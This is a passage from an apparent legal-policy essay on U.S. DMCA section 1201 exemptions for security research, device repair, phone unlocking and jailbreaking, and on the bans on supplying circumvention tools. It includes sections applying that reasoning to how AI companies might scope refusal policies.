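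Under the last condition, the researcher must use her findings primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or the people who use them, and she may not use or keep the findings in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. This guards against selling the flaw to criminals, threatening to publish it unless the manufacturer pays, or posting a method for copying the software.

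The current text is more generous than the 2010 version, which, like the permanent exemption for security testing, focused on the security of a computer's owner or operator. A public talk that warns every patient with the same pump clearly fits the current text, and the word "primarily" allows the speaker to advance her career as well.

The condition is also awkward because no one can check it before the act, or even immediately after it. If a researcher breaks a lock in March, whether she was entitled to may depend on what happens to her findings in October. The text also doesn't specify whose use counts. If she publishes a careful paper and a criminal exploits it, a court would probably consider only her own use, but a nervous university lawyer might not want to rely on that.

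### Safety, disclosure and piracy

Manufacturers and copyright owners have opposed most of these changes. In 2018 they argued that loosening the limits would make the class too broad, encourage infringement, and endanger public safety and national security. They also said researchers' fears rested on unreasonable readings of the text. Six parties opposed at least some of the changes proposed in 2021, arguing that the exemption already allowed enough research.

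The safety argument against the exemption is that it permits people to alter the software in a car or a pump, which can hurt someone. Researchers reply that the ban on breaking locks mostly restrains people who care about the law, and that someone who plans to attack a hospital would break the locks anyway. Other laws on hacking, medical devices and road safety still apply to everyone, and the agencies that enforce them know more about those dangers than the Copyright Office does. The Justice Department's position is strong evidence for the researchers, because its prosecutors would have to deal with the consequences if the exemption helped criminals.

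Conditions on disclosure are harder to write. The exemption does not require researchers to warn the manufacturer before publishing or give it time to write a patch. An insulin pump manufacturer, for example, can fairly object that publishing a flaw tells attackers about it while patients are still wearing the pump. Many researchers already warn the company and wait a fixed period, often ninety days, before publishing.

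Researchers have good reasons to resist a legal duty to warn the company before publishing a flaw. The company may use the time to threaten a lawsuit instead of fixing the product, and attackers may have found the flaw already. A fixed deadline also wouldn't suit every product, because a company can update a web browser overnight, but a fix for a medical device may need months of testing. The condition that findings be used primarily for safety lets a court take all this into account, but it leaves researchers less certain in advance whether the exemption covers them.

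Piracy is the objection closest to the purpose of copyright law. The lock that stops people from tampering with a games console's software also stops them from playing copied games, so a published account of how to get past it can help both researchers and pirates. Researchers answer that the exemption gives them no right to infringe or to supply lock-breaking tools, and that it excludes anyone who uses or keeps the findings in a way that facilitates infringement. These conditions cover the researcher's own behaviour but can't control what her readers do, though copying games is illegal with or without the exemption.

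Opponents did better on the evidence. In both 2018 and 2021 the Register kept the conditions on purpose and use because researchers had not given specific examples of harm from them. The Register applied the standard fairly, but it suits this kind of harm poorly, since a researcher who abandons a project because she isn't sure what "solely" means produces no paper or lawsuit, and often no record. The device list was easier to challenge because a researcher could name a device it left out.

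### The 2026 renewal petitions

Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Steven Bellovin, an emeritus professor at Columbia, belonged to the group that won the 2015 exemption. On 24 August 2026 they petitioned the Office to renew it (*Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*).

They report that in the past three years copyright holders have threatened one of them with litigation over his research on voting system software. They also say they know of software companies that have threatened other researchers, as well as journalists who report on security research. They do not name the companies or the people threatened.

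The petition also describes the Voting Village, an event at the annual DEF CON hacker convention where members of the public examine voting equipment. Participants have found flaws in several systems that American election authorities were using at the time, and written working exploits for them. According to Blaze and Bellovin, the exemption protects organisers and participants from lawsuits under section 1201.

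The petitioners' lawyer, Andrea Matwyshyn, signed the form for them under penalty of perjury. That makes the form decent evidence that companies still make threats, but it doesn't show how serious the threats were, what came of them, or how many researchers gave up.

The threats also came while the exemption was in force, so it evidently does not stop companies from sending threatening letters. It does give the researcher's lawyer a basis for replying, but the strength of that reply depends on the exemption's conditions. A company can easily allege that a researcher had a second motive or that her test was unsafe, and she may be unable to refute the allegation without going to court.

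A second *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, filed the same day by Michael Specter, supports the general picture. Specter, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tests voting machines, phones, home routers and printers. He cites interviews that Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas published in 2026 about researchers' experiences of legal risk, in which the DMCA remained a worry. He also cites July 2026 guidance from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on how software makers should work with outside researchers. A federal agency was therefore encouraging research that federal law might forbid without the exemption.

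The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 petitions to renew exemptions. The exemption for good-faith security research is among those the Register intends to recommend renewing, which would extend it from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Conduct or credentials

The exemption does not require a degree, a licence, an employer or a clean record. A professor and a seventeen-year-old at the Voting Village must meet the same conditions, all of which concern what they do and why.

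The Librarian drafted another exemption in the same 2021 rule differently. That exemption, which the U.S. Copyright Office recommended, lets researchers break the locks on films and ebooks to run statistical analyses on large collections, but only if they are affiliated with a nonprofit college or university or work under the direction of a researcher who is. The institution must be accredited, and the rule specifies what kinds of degree it must offer.

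The reason for the difference is that a university that stores thousands of decrypted films could do great damage if they leaked, so it makes sense to ask whether the institution can guard them. Its credential is evidence of secure storage. The security researcher usually has one program on one device, and her university's accreditation is very little evidence of whether she will disconnect the pump from a patient before she tests it.

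A credential requirement would also exclude capable security researchers, many of whom are self-taught, self-employed, or still at school. If the Librarian required a licence, someone would have to issue it, and manufacturers would surely lobby over the criteria. A licence would not stop a researcher from selling a flaw to a criminal.

The changes since 2015 followed the same logic. The device list, the word "controlled" and the condition on other laws were all indirect tests of whether research was dangerous, and each also excluded safe research. The remaining conditions describe the danger more directly but are harder to verify. An official can look up an accreditation in a minute, but a judge may need a trial to determine someone's purpose.

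In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the hacking statute for good-faith security research, and it took its definition of that research almost word for word from the exemption. Prosecutors can apply such a definition because they investigate after the event and can demand emails and question witnesses.

### What a model could observe

An AI model has to decide before the event, and in an ordinary chat it has only the conversation to go on. If an AI company copied the exemption's conditions into its usage policy, the model could observe some of what it needed:

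| Condition | What the conversation may show | What the model can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful acquisition, or the owner's authorisation | A claim of ownership, a pasted letter, or a target that plainly belongs to someone else | Whether the claim or the letter is genuine |
| Sole purpose of security research | Whether the help requested fits the stated purpose | Any other purpose that the user keeps to herself |
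| Environment designed to avoid harm | The test set-up that the user describes | Whether the set-up exists and what else is connected to it |
| Use of the findings for safety | A stated plan to report, publish or sell them | What the user does after the conversation ends |

A user's claim to be a researcher is weak evidence on its own, because an attacker can make the same claim. A contradiction between what she says she is doing and what she asks for is stronger evidence. Suppose a user says she is testing her own insulin pump, then asks how to find every pump within radio range of a hospital ward, or how to erase the record of her connection. Someone testing a pump on her own desk needs neither. The model can refuse those requests without deciding whether she is a researcher.

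Lying is also less risky in a chat. Petitioners for renewal swear to their statements under penalty of perjury, and a researcher who misuses the exemption can end up in court under her own name. A user who lies to a chatbot risks losing an account. Some AI companies vet security professionals for this reason, which brings back the credential requirement that the exemption avoids.

The model has one advantage over a court because it can shape what the user does next. It can explain how to test the pump on a bench with no patient attached, and write code that works only through a cable to a device the user physically has. An attacker could adapt that code, so this would be a poor safeguard for the most dangerous requests. For ordinary requests, the model can build safe testing conditions into its answer instead of relying on the user's word that the testing will be safe.

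A company should be most reluctant to copy the word "solely". The model can't detect a hidden second purpose, so the condition would exclude an honest student who mentions that she also hopes to earn a reward, but not someone who lies. A policy could instead limit what the answer enables, for example by allowing a demonstration that the flaw exists but no code that spreads from one device to another. The model can check its draft against that limit before sending it. It can't check how someone uses the findings, so the company would have to enforce a condition on their use later, from account records and reports of attacks.

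## Drawing the boundaries of a class: the repair exemptions

Since 2018, security researchers have not been limited to a list of approved devices, but repairers still are. A restaurant owner may break the digital locks on her delivery van, her home dishwasher and, since 2024, her restaurant's soft-serve machine in order to repair them. She probably can't legally break the lock on the restaurant's commercial dishwasher, which wasn't designed for consumers and doesn't prepare food. The software does much the same job in all four machines, but people had brought the Copyright Office evidence about only the first three.

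### From tractors to soft-serve machines

| Year | What the Librarian added | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Cars, trucks and farm vehicles | The owner had to break the lock; entertainment and telematics programs excluded; a one-year wait |
| 2018 | Smartphones, home appliances and home systems such as heating; looser terms for vehicles | No general permission for other devices |
| 2021 | Any device designed primarily for consumers; boats; medical devices and systems | On game consoles, only the optical drive |
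| 2024 | Retail-level commercial food-preparation equipment; access to vehicles' operating data | No other commercial or industrial equipment |

The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the 2015 exemption for vehicle owners because drivers could alter their engine software and pollute more, an objection that had little to do with copyright. The Librarian granted the exemption anyway, but delayed it for a year and withheld it from anyone who broke environmental or road safety rules.

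Three years later, the U.S. Copyright Office (2018) dropped the requirement that owners do the work themselves and added phones and home equipment. In 2021 repair advocates asked for an exemption covering every device that contains software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) covered every device designed primarily for consumers, so advocates did not have to make separate requests for toothbrushes, toys and exercise bikes.

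The permitted uses also vary by product. A farmer may lawfully modify a function of her tractor, but the owner of a washing machine may only maintain it or restore it to its specifications. Even the vehicle exemption did not clearly cover an owner who wanted to read her van's data to plan routes or save fuel, because nothing was broken. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Register therefore recommended a separate exemption in 2024 for accessing, storing and sharing vehicle data.

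### When evidence about one machine counts for another

A House committee said that a class should be a narrow and focused subset of the broad categories in copyright law. Even for a narrow class, the Register can't examine every model of every machine. She has to decide from examples what is likely to happen over the next three years, whereas a judge in an infringement case considers something a particular person did.

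She therefore asks whether the users, uses and locks are similar enough for the same evidence to cover them all. Suppose supporters have documented repairs to soft-serve machines and want an exemption that also covers factory robots. They would need to show that owners of both face a similar obstacle, that copyright law permits repairing both for similar reasons, and that breaking either lock exposes the same sort of software.

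The legal argument carries over fairly easily from one kind of device to another. A repairer uses embedded software for its function and usually has to use all of it. If the manufacturer sells the software only as part of the machine, it doesn't lose a software sale when someone repairs the machine. The Register relied on this similarity when she considered medical devices in 2021. She cited the Office's earlier conclusion that diagnosis and repair are probably "transformative", which in fair-use law means that they put a work to a new purpose.

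Evidence of harm is harder to transfer from one kind of device to another. A carmaker that buys two hundred robots can insist on the service codes before it signs the contract. Someone who runs a single ice cream franchise must take the machine the franchise specifies, on the manufacturer's terms. Even if the locks are identical and the repairs equally lawful, the ban on circumvention may do real harm only to the franchisee. To show that it also harms robot owners, supporters of an exemption need an example of a robot owner who couldn't get the codes.

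The result of the test also depends on how closely the drafter compares the devices. A pacemaker and a toaster are both machines that run software, and two toasters from rival makers may have different locks. I expect any drafter could find a likeness or a difference if she wanted to. A difference matters only if it would change one of the legal findings, and the Register needs to say which finding.

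### The 2024 request for all commercial equipment

In 2023, Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and iFixit, which sells parts and publishes repair guides, asked for an exemption covering all commercial and industrial equipment. Their best-known example was the Taylor soft-serve machine, whose frequent breakdowns at McDonald's had become a national joke. The machine can stop with an error code that its operator can't understand, and the menu technicians use is locked. iFixit bought one and took it apart to show the problem.

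The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's antitrust division supported the request in a joint comment. They discussed soft-serve machines, proprietary diagnostic kits, business computer systems and programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory lines. They were concerned about competition, because an owner who can't get past the lock has to hire the manufacturer's technician at the manufacturer's price.

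NTIA also supported the whole class. In its advice, which the U.S. Copyright Office published, it warned against exemptions so narrow that the rulemaking has to go device by device, "placing form over substance". To address opponents' concerns, it would have added a statement that the exemption was not a defence to liability under other laws or for breach of contract. If the Register still found the class too broad, NTIA would have accepted excluding specific types of equipment or defining repair more narrowly for them.

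The Register recommended exempting only one part of the class, retail-level commercial food-preparation equipment. The evidence on soft-serve machines described a particular lock, a recognisable group of owners and repairs that the lock prevented. Supporters offered much less evidence about the other equipment, and she did not accept a record mostly about restaurant machines as grounds for exempting factory controllers and business servers. The term "retail-level" also excludes equipment in food factories.

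Her decision is easy to defend on the evidence. "Commercial and industrial equipment" includes everything from cash registers to a power station's turbine controls, and it would be rash to permit work on turbines based only on evidence about ice cream machines. But her reasoning about repair would support a broader exemption than the one she chose. Nobody has suggested that the software in a commercial dishwasher is more expressive than the software in a soft-serve machine, or that fixing the dishwasher would hurt software sales. The exemption leaves out commercial dishwashers because nobody documented the problems their owners face.

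NTIA's proposal to exempt a broad class of machines, with listed exclusions, would have shifted the work of providing evidence from repairers to manufacturers. Repairers must find a witness for each machine if the exemption lists only the permitted ones. Under NTIA's approach, a turbine manufacturer would have to explain why its product is different, which it is well placed to do. An official who can revise the rule only every three years has some reason to worry that nobody will ask to exclude a dangerous machine until after the exemption takes effect.

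### The manufacturers' lawsuit

The medical device exemption began with a request from two repair companies, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment. According to TechNation, a magazine for hospital equipment technicians, the companies asked to break locks on medical devices and systems to diagnose, maintain and repair them, and to access related files such as manuals. Opponents argued that authorised repair services were adequate. The Librarian granted the exemption in October 2021.

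Two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. A district court dismissed the case the next year without deciding whether the exemption was sound. The judge reasoned that the Library is part of "the Congress" and so is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*.

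The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, on 7 June 2024. Judge Neomi Rao wrote for a 2–1 majority, according to the Free State Foundation's *D.C. Circuit Affirms APA Reviewability of Copyright Exemptions Rules* (2024). The majority held that exemption rules "are subject to the APA just like other copyright rules" and sent the case back. The government did not seek further review, according to Reid's *The Future of Copyright Rulemaking*. Reid, a law professor, welcomes judicial review of the rulemaking and also thinks the exemption deserved to survive it.

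Two courts have upheld the exemption for medical device repair. Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025) reports that Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Library in July 2025, finding its explanations "thorough and well-reasoned". The D.C. Circuit considered all four fair-use factors and affirmed her decision on 1 September 2026. That decision was on the merits, though Gayed's newsletter calls it a dismissal. LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reprints the D.C. Circuit's opinion, written by Judge Childs.

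On the purpose of the use, the court accepted that a repairer who uses the operating software to fix a broken machine is putting it to a new use. Her customers pay for her labour, not for the software. The associations had compared her to someone who sells tickets to an illegally downloaded film, but the court replied that showing a pirated film doesn't restore a broken one.

The other factors took less argument. The software is functional, so it is far from the core of what copyright protects. The Register had given little weight to the use of the whole program when a repair requires it. As for the market, the Register had found that manufacturers sell the software with the machine and that it has no value on its own. Manufacturers can lose repair business to competitors, but copyright does not protect against that kind of loss.

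The reasoning about purpose is the most debatable part. After the repair, the software runs the scanner as it did before, and a technician who uses it to test the scanner is arguably using it as intended. But the court only had to decide whether the Librarian's decision was lawful, reasoned and supported by the record, and the associations had to show that it wasn't.

Their earlier statements made that difficult. In court they argued that manufacturers make and license separate repair software, so an outsider who repairs a machine with it is using it for its original purpose without paying. But one association had told the Copyright Office that there was "no independent market for the medical imaging device software" apart from the devices, and both associations had said the software's purpose was to make the device operate.

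That description had suited the opponents' earlier argument against the exemption. In 2023 the Supreme Court had ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph, holding that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair use. Opponents therefore told the Office that manufacturers and repairers both used the software to run the device. The Register was not persuaded, and in court the same statements became evidence that there was no separate market for repair software.

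At the hearing in May 2026, one judge suggested that the associations had "overshot" by including the software that merely operates the machines, according to *Med Device Groups 'Overshot' In Fair Use Args, Judge Says* (Weld, 2026). The panel also suggested that it was too late to confine the challenge to diagnostic and repair tools, according to *Med Tech Groups’ Device Exemption Challenge Meets Wary Court* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

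### The exemption reopens

Comments on the renewal petitions were due on 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after the ruling. The court had faulted the associations for never documenting a distinct body of repair software. AdvaMed's sworn declarations addressed that gap, and in October the U.S. Copyright Office sent the exemption to full review.

Eight parties had petitioned for renewal. Gayed reports one comment in support and four against. The opponents included AdvaMed, Philips North America and a coalition of trade associations for the film, recording and video game industries. The entertainment groups don't make scanners, but they presumably care because the Register applies her reasoning about one kind of device to others, which could include games consoles.

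The Office's position is consistent with the court's ruling, because the judges had asked whether the old record supported the old decision, and the Office had to consider whether that record was still reliable. The existing exemption runs until October 2027, so no one has lost permission yet.

If AdvaMed's account is right, the Register may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. She grouped the software by the machine it serves, but the fair-use argument depends on how the manufacturer sells it. Unlike the operating program that comes with a scanner, a diagnostic program that the manufacturer licenses separately has its own market, and its original purpose is repair, so the analysis of two of the four fair-use factors could change.

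She could keep the exemption for operating software and decide separately on service software. That would follow the legal difference closely, but it might give repairers little they can use, because they asked for diagnostic software and data files from the start. She should also ask whether independent repairers can buy the separate licences. If licence holders refuse to sell to them, the existence of a market is weak evidence that repairers have an alternative.

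### Patient safety in a copyright proceeding

Manufacturers say the exemption endangers patients. After the 2024 ruling, AdvaMed said it was suing to stop "unauthorized and unregulated repair companies" from hacking into life-saving devices. MITA's parent organisation, NEMA (2024), similarly complained about outsiders breaking into the software of surgical robots, CT scanners and MRI machines.

The word "unregulated" is partly accurate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to follow quality rules when they service devices, but it has not generally enforced those rules against independent repairers. A badly calibrated scanner could give a patient too much radiation or hide a tumour. A technician who gets past a lock could also leave the machine open to attackers.

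Repairers point out that a broken scanner is also dangerous. One independent company, AMT Imaging Solutions, told the Copyright Office that without lawful access, hospitals would lose a competing service and patients would wait longer when equipment failed. The lock keeps out anyone the manufacturer hasn't authorised, competent or not, including a hospital's own engineers. Nathan Proctor of the consumer group U.S. PIRG, quoted in TechNation, accuses companies of exploiting "a quirk in copyright law" to block repair.

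In June 2024 the FDA, the agency best placed to judge whether such repairs are safe, sent the Copyright Office a letter, *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024). DOTmed quotes the agency's view that an exemption solely for repair "would not necessarily and materially jeopardize the safety and effectiveness of medical devices" with respect to cybersecurity. The FDA did not extend its support to modifying devices. Robert Kerwin, general counsel of IAMERS, a trade group for independent equipment dealers and servicers, notes that the Register cited the FDA's view when she recommended renewal.

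The letter seriously weakens the claim that the exemption conflicts with federal safety policy, but it doesn't establish that independent repairs are as good as the manufacturer's. The FDA confined its statement to cybersecurity, and the phrase "not necessarily and materially" allows for some added risk. In a 2018 report to Congress, the agency had found too little evidence to say whether servicing posed a widespread public health problem, though it said many independent firms did good work.

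A separate dispute is whether the Copyright Office should consider safety at all. The statute's catch-all factor is broad enough to include it, and it would be strange to forbid the Librarian from considering deaths. Manufacturers can also argue that relying on the FDA for safety does little good if the FDA leaves independent repairers alone.

The case against using section 1201 to keep repairs safe is stronger. Copyright law protects the lock whether or not it makes anyone safer, and a manufacturer can give its service keys to an incompetent contractor without violating section 1201. If the FDA has chosen not to regulate independent repairers, the Register shouldn't reverse that choice through copyright law. NTIA made a similar objection when Author Services, a company opposing the exemption for consumer devices, argued that repair threatened manufacturers' control over their reputation.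 NTIA answered that the ban isn't meant to protect reputations.

The Register handled the FDA letter sensibly. She checked the safety claim against the evidence and gave weight to the agency that knew the subject. She did not try to write safety rules for scanners, which her office would have done badly.

### How broad should an AI permission be?

Copyright law doesn't limit what an AI company can consider when it sets its refusal policy, so the company can and should consider safety directly. But it has the same problem as the Register in deciding how far a permission extends. Suppose its policy lets a model help owners diagnose locked equipment, and the staff who wrote it had seen requests about phones and tractors. If they list only those two, they can defend both, but the model will refuse to help a restaurant owner with a broken soft-serve machine, even though her request is no more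 dangerous than a farmer's request about a tractor.

If policy writers permit help with all equipment, an average can mislead them. Suppose 10,000 requests for such help arrive, and 50 of them (0.5 per cent) are malicious. If the harm from answering a malicious request is 100 times the benefit of answering a legitimate one, answering everybody is better than refusing everybody, because the two are equal only when about 1 per cent of requests are malicious.

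But suppose 500 of those requests concern hospital infusion pumps, including 40 of the 50 malicious ones. The malicious share is then 8 per cent for pumps and about 0.1 per cent for everything else. If each legitimate answer counts as one unit of benefit, the broad permission has a net benefit of 4,950 units. Excluding the pumps raises it to 8,490, even though 460 honest people lose their answers. Those 460 people would be good candidates for some form of vetting.

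The company can look for such differences by reviewing a random sample of requests for each type of equipment. If reviewers find no misuse in 300 requests, they can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, provided they can recognise misuse. This assumption is generous because a careful attacker writes like a technician. Rare machines may also have fewer than 300 requests to review.

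The staff then have to reason by analogy, as the Register does. They can usefully compare the new case with the facts that justified the original permission on three points: what a misused answer could do, whether it would work on other people's machines, and how much it adds to the published manual. A commercial dishwasher resembles a soft-serve machine on all three, while an infusion pump does not, even if the same company made both locks.

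For most everyday subjects, NTIA's approach suits an AI company better than the Register's. The company can permit the broad category, exclude the types it has evidence against, and correct a mistake within days instead of waiting three years. When one wrong answer could help kill thousands of people, a correction would come too late, so the company should permit only the cases it has examined and accept that it will refuse some harmless requests.

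## Unlocking and jailbreaking devices: permission to act but not to supply tools

The owner of a smart TV can legally break its digital lock to install an app that the manufacturer doesn't offer. It may still be illegal for anyone to give her the program she needs. The Librarian can exempt people from the ban on breaking locks, but not from the separate bans on supplying the tools.

### Two exemptions for interoperability

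Interoperability is the ability of products from different companies to work together. A phone needs it to connect to another carrier's network, and an app needs it to run on a manufacturer's operating system. Companies can use digital locks to prevent both, often for commercial reasons. A carrier that sells phones at a discount wants customers to stay long enough to repay the discount, and a manufacturer may want every app to come from its own store.

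Unlocking a phone or other wireless device means bypassing the software that ties it to one network. An unlocked phone may still need jailbreaking before it can run outside apps, and jailbreaking a phone doesn't necessarily unlock it.

| Year | Unlocking | Device jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Phones | No exemption |
| 2010 | Used phones | Smartphones |
| 2012 | Only phones acquired by late January 2013 | Smartphones again; tablets refused |
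| 2014 | Congress restores the 2010 exemption | No change |
| 2015 | Adds used tablets, mobile hotspots and wearable devices | Adds tablets and smart TVs |
| 2018 | Adds unused devices of the same kinds | Adds voice assistants |
| 2021 | Any wireless device | Adds streaming devices and routers |

In 2012 a coalition of film, music, publishing and software associations argued that phone owners didn't need a jailbreaking exemption because the permanent exemption for reverse engineering already set the terms for interoperability. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Register thought it unclear at best whether that exemption applied, so she considered the request on its merits.

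Her predecessor had found in 2010 that jailbreaking was fair use, and she saw no reason to depart from it. Owners were modifying their own phones for personal use. They altered only functional parts of the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, and often very little of it. Smartphones had also become more common since the first exemption, which suggested that the exemption hadn't hurt the market. The associations warned about pirated apps, but the record showed no significant relationship between jailbreaking and piracy.

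### Why smart TVs qualified and game consoles did not

EFF, the digital rights group, also asked for an exemption for tablets in 2012. The Register refused because she couldn't tell which devices the term covered. An e-book reader, a handheld game player or even a laptop might count as a tablet, and these devices run different kinds of software for different purposes. NTIA thought EFF had defined the term well enough.

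In 2015 the Register solved the problem by describing eligible devices by what they do. The exemption now covers portable devices designed mainly to run a wide variety of programs, including tablets but not devices built for one kind of media. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office issues DMCA exemptions for automotive software, jailbreaking smart TVs* (2015) reports that NTIA wanted to include e-book readers and other specialised devices.

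Smart TVs got their own exemption the same year, at the request of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software. NTIA thought smart TVs closely resembled mobile devices, but the exemption was narrower than the Conservancy had wanted.

The jailbreaking exemption was extended to voice assistants such as the Amazon Echo in 2018. Opponents argued that these simple devices had fewer security options than a computer, so jailbreaking them would make piracy easier. NTIA replied that the opponents hadn't explained why infringement was more likely on a speaker than on a phone. The U.S. Copyright Office's Acting Register also noted evidence that subscription services typically protect their streams with separate locks. Breaking the lock on a speaker's firmware therefore doesn't automatically give someone free music.

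She still restricted the exemption by purpose in response to the concern. The current regulation, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, restricts the smart TV exemption in the same way. The owner must break the lock "for the sole purpose of enabling interoperability" between lawfully obtained applications and the TV's programs. The circumvention must also be "not accomplished for the purpose of gaining unauthorized access to other copyrighted works". So the owner may break the lock to install an outside app that displays family photos, but not to watch films without paying.

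The wording varies between devices in ways an owner could easily miss. The exemptions for phones and voice assistants also let her remove preinstalled software. The smart TV exemption doesn't mention removal, so an owner who only wants to delete an advertising program can't be sure it covers her. The phone exemption lacks the clause about other copyrighted works, but it still requires that the apps be lawfully obtained.

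Game consoles have never qualified for a jailbreaking exemption. EFF asked for one in 2012, and the Register refused. The lock on a console protects the games as well as the console's own software, and opponents presented evidence that people who broke it often went on to play pirated copies. On a smart TV, by contrast, separate locks can still protect films after the owner breaks the firmware lock.

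By 2021 EFF was no longer seeking to include consoles. Its request to extend the smart TV exemption to streaming devices excluded them, along with DVD and Blu-ray players, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The exemption for repairing a console's optical drive reflects the same concern about piracy by requiring the repairer to restore any lock she disabled.

The risk of piracy is a better reason to exclude game consoles than the one that keeps commercial dishwashers out of the repair exemptions, because it concerns what the lock protects. But the exclusion also shuts out people who want to run lawful homemade programs on a console they own. The Register could have tried a purpose clause for them, as she did for smart TVs, but she would have had to rely on it much more heavily, because breaking the lock would let any owner play pirated games, whatever their reason for breaking it.

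### How Congress restored phone unlocking

The Librarian had exempted phone unlocking in 2006 and 2010. In 2012 consumer groups and small carriers asked for the exemption again. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, replied that the largest carriers already had liberal unlocking policies and that customers could easily buy unlocked phones. It also complained of traffickers who bought subsidised phones in bulk, unlocked them and resold them abroad.

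The Register agreed that buyers of new phones had ample alternatives. She found that only older phones still needed an exemption, since their owners might have trouble getting a code from a carrier after their contract ended. The new exemption therefore covered only phones that people acquired by 26 January 2013, ninety days after it took effect. NTIA objected that buying a second phone was not a reasonable alternative for someone who already had one.

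Even the owner of an older phone faced demanding conditions. She had to first ask the carrier to unlock it and allow a reasonable time for a response. She also had to own both the phone and the copy of the software on it. Federal appeals courts had used different tests to decide whether a customer owns software or only licenses it, and the Register concluded that the law was indeterminate. Phone owners therefore had to judge for themselves whether they owned their copies.

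Campaigners responded by collecting 114,000 signatures on a petition to the White House, according to RCR Wireless, a telecommunications news site. Signatures count for little in the triennial rulemaking, but politicians pay attention to them. The Obama administration supported letting people use their phones on any network they chose and worked with carriers on a voluntary agreement, according to the White House's *Statement from the President on Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act* (2014). Congress passed that Act in July 2014. It restored the 2010 exemption and required the Librarian to consider other wireless devices in the next round.

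The Act also settled who may help. U.S. Congress' *113th Congress Public Law 144* lets the owner initiate the unlocking herself or direct another person to do it. The fuller text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States* also lets a wireless carrier do it at her direction. The unlocking must be meant to connect the owner or a family member to a network whose operator permits the connection. An owner can therefore ask a shop or a relative for help, which she couldn't clearly do under the 2012 exemption.

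An earlier House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2014), said that this part of the law did not permit bulk unlocking, but Congress left that sentence out of the final Act. The Act's wording still suits families better than recyclers, who unlock phones for unknown future buyers.

The restored exemption was due for review in the Librarian's next ruling, in 2015, like any other. EFF called the Act a "partial victory", and RCR Wireless warned that the law would last only until that ruling. But the Act's rule on who may help with unlocking also applies to any unlocking exemption that the Librarian adopts later, and it is still in the regulations.

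The Librarian has broadened the unlocking exemption since then. In 2018 recyclers asked that it cover every wireless device, new or used, and nobody filed an objection. The Acting Register added unused devices. She thought any harm from phone trafficking probably didn't affect the value of the software, and that carriers might sue under other laws, such as unfair competition law. She declined to add home security devices, farm equipment and vehicle trackers because nobody had shown that they could connect to another network once unlocked. Three years later recyclers produced evidence that many kinds of device contain the same wireless modem, and the Register extended the exemption to all wireless devices.

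Congress took less than two years to reverse a decision that affected tens of millions of phone owners. A petition against the decision had drawn 114,000 signatures. Few other groups of users could expect so quick a response. A restaurant owner with a locked dishwasher has much the same complaint, but probably too few people share it to produce a petition of that size.

### The bans on supplying tools

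Section 1201(a)(2) forbids making, importing, offering to the public, providing or otherwise trafficking in tools for breaking access controls. Section 1201(b) does the same for tools that defeat copy controls. Both cover services and parts of products as well as whole programs and devices.

A tool is illegal under (a)(2) if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
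- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

Most general-purpose products pass these tests. A screwdriver doesn't become a circumvention device because someone uses it to open a game console. But a program that only removes the lock from one brand of TV probably fails the first test, even if its users plan to do something lawful.

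Posting a tool online can count as supplying it. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against *2600*, a hacker magazine that had published a program for decrypting DVDs. The order also barred the magazine from knowingly linking to copies on other websites.

An exemption doesn't protect people who supply the tools, because it is a defence only against a claim of breaking the lock. The film studies professor may decrypt her DVD, but a studio could still sue the person who gave her the decryption program.

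Congress allowed people who qualify for the permanent exemptions on reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing to develop the tools they need and, in some circumstances, share them. It evidently understood that permission to break a lock is of little use without a way to do it. But it didn't extend the permission to make and share tools to the temporary exemptions.

A device owner who can program may be able to write her own tool, though the word "manufacture" in the statute leaves some doubt about that. Other owners must find a helper or a program, and whoever supplies it may be breaking the law. Even then, an owner who stays within her exemption doesn't violate the ban on circumvention.

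### What the Copyright Office has said about helpers

In its 2017 study of section 1201, the U.S. Copyright Office recognised this difficulty and recommended that Congress let the Librarian authorise third parties to assist people who have a temporary exemption. Congress had not done so by the time of the 2018 and 2021 rules, both of which say that the Librarian cannot make exceptions to the tool bans.

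In 2018, vehicle repair advocates asked the Copyright Office to let outsiders assist owners and to let people distribute repair tools. Opponents said either change would permit illegal trafficking. NTIA supported outside help but thought selling software tools was likely to be trafficking.

The Acting Register dropped the requirement that vehicle owners do the work themselves, but she took no view on whether particular kinds of third-party assistance would violate the tool bans. She said only that people must analyse that separately. The exemption could now cover an independent mechanic who broke the lock on a customer's van, but it left open whether advertising that work counted as offering an illegal "service".

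The Register has since recommended exemptions that explicitly cover helpers, such as people who retrieve medical device data on a patient's behalf or access a vehicle's operating data for its owner. This wording protects helpers from claims that they broke the lock, but not from claims that they sold a circumvention service, because the Librarian has no power over the ban on selling such services.

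Mechanics and recyclers work openly despite this uncertainty, and a manufacturer might look foolish suing one for doing what the Librarian allows owners to do. But a small business seeking insurance or a loan to expand would prefer a clearer answer.

### Should the tool bans stay?

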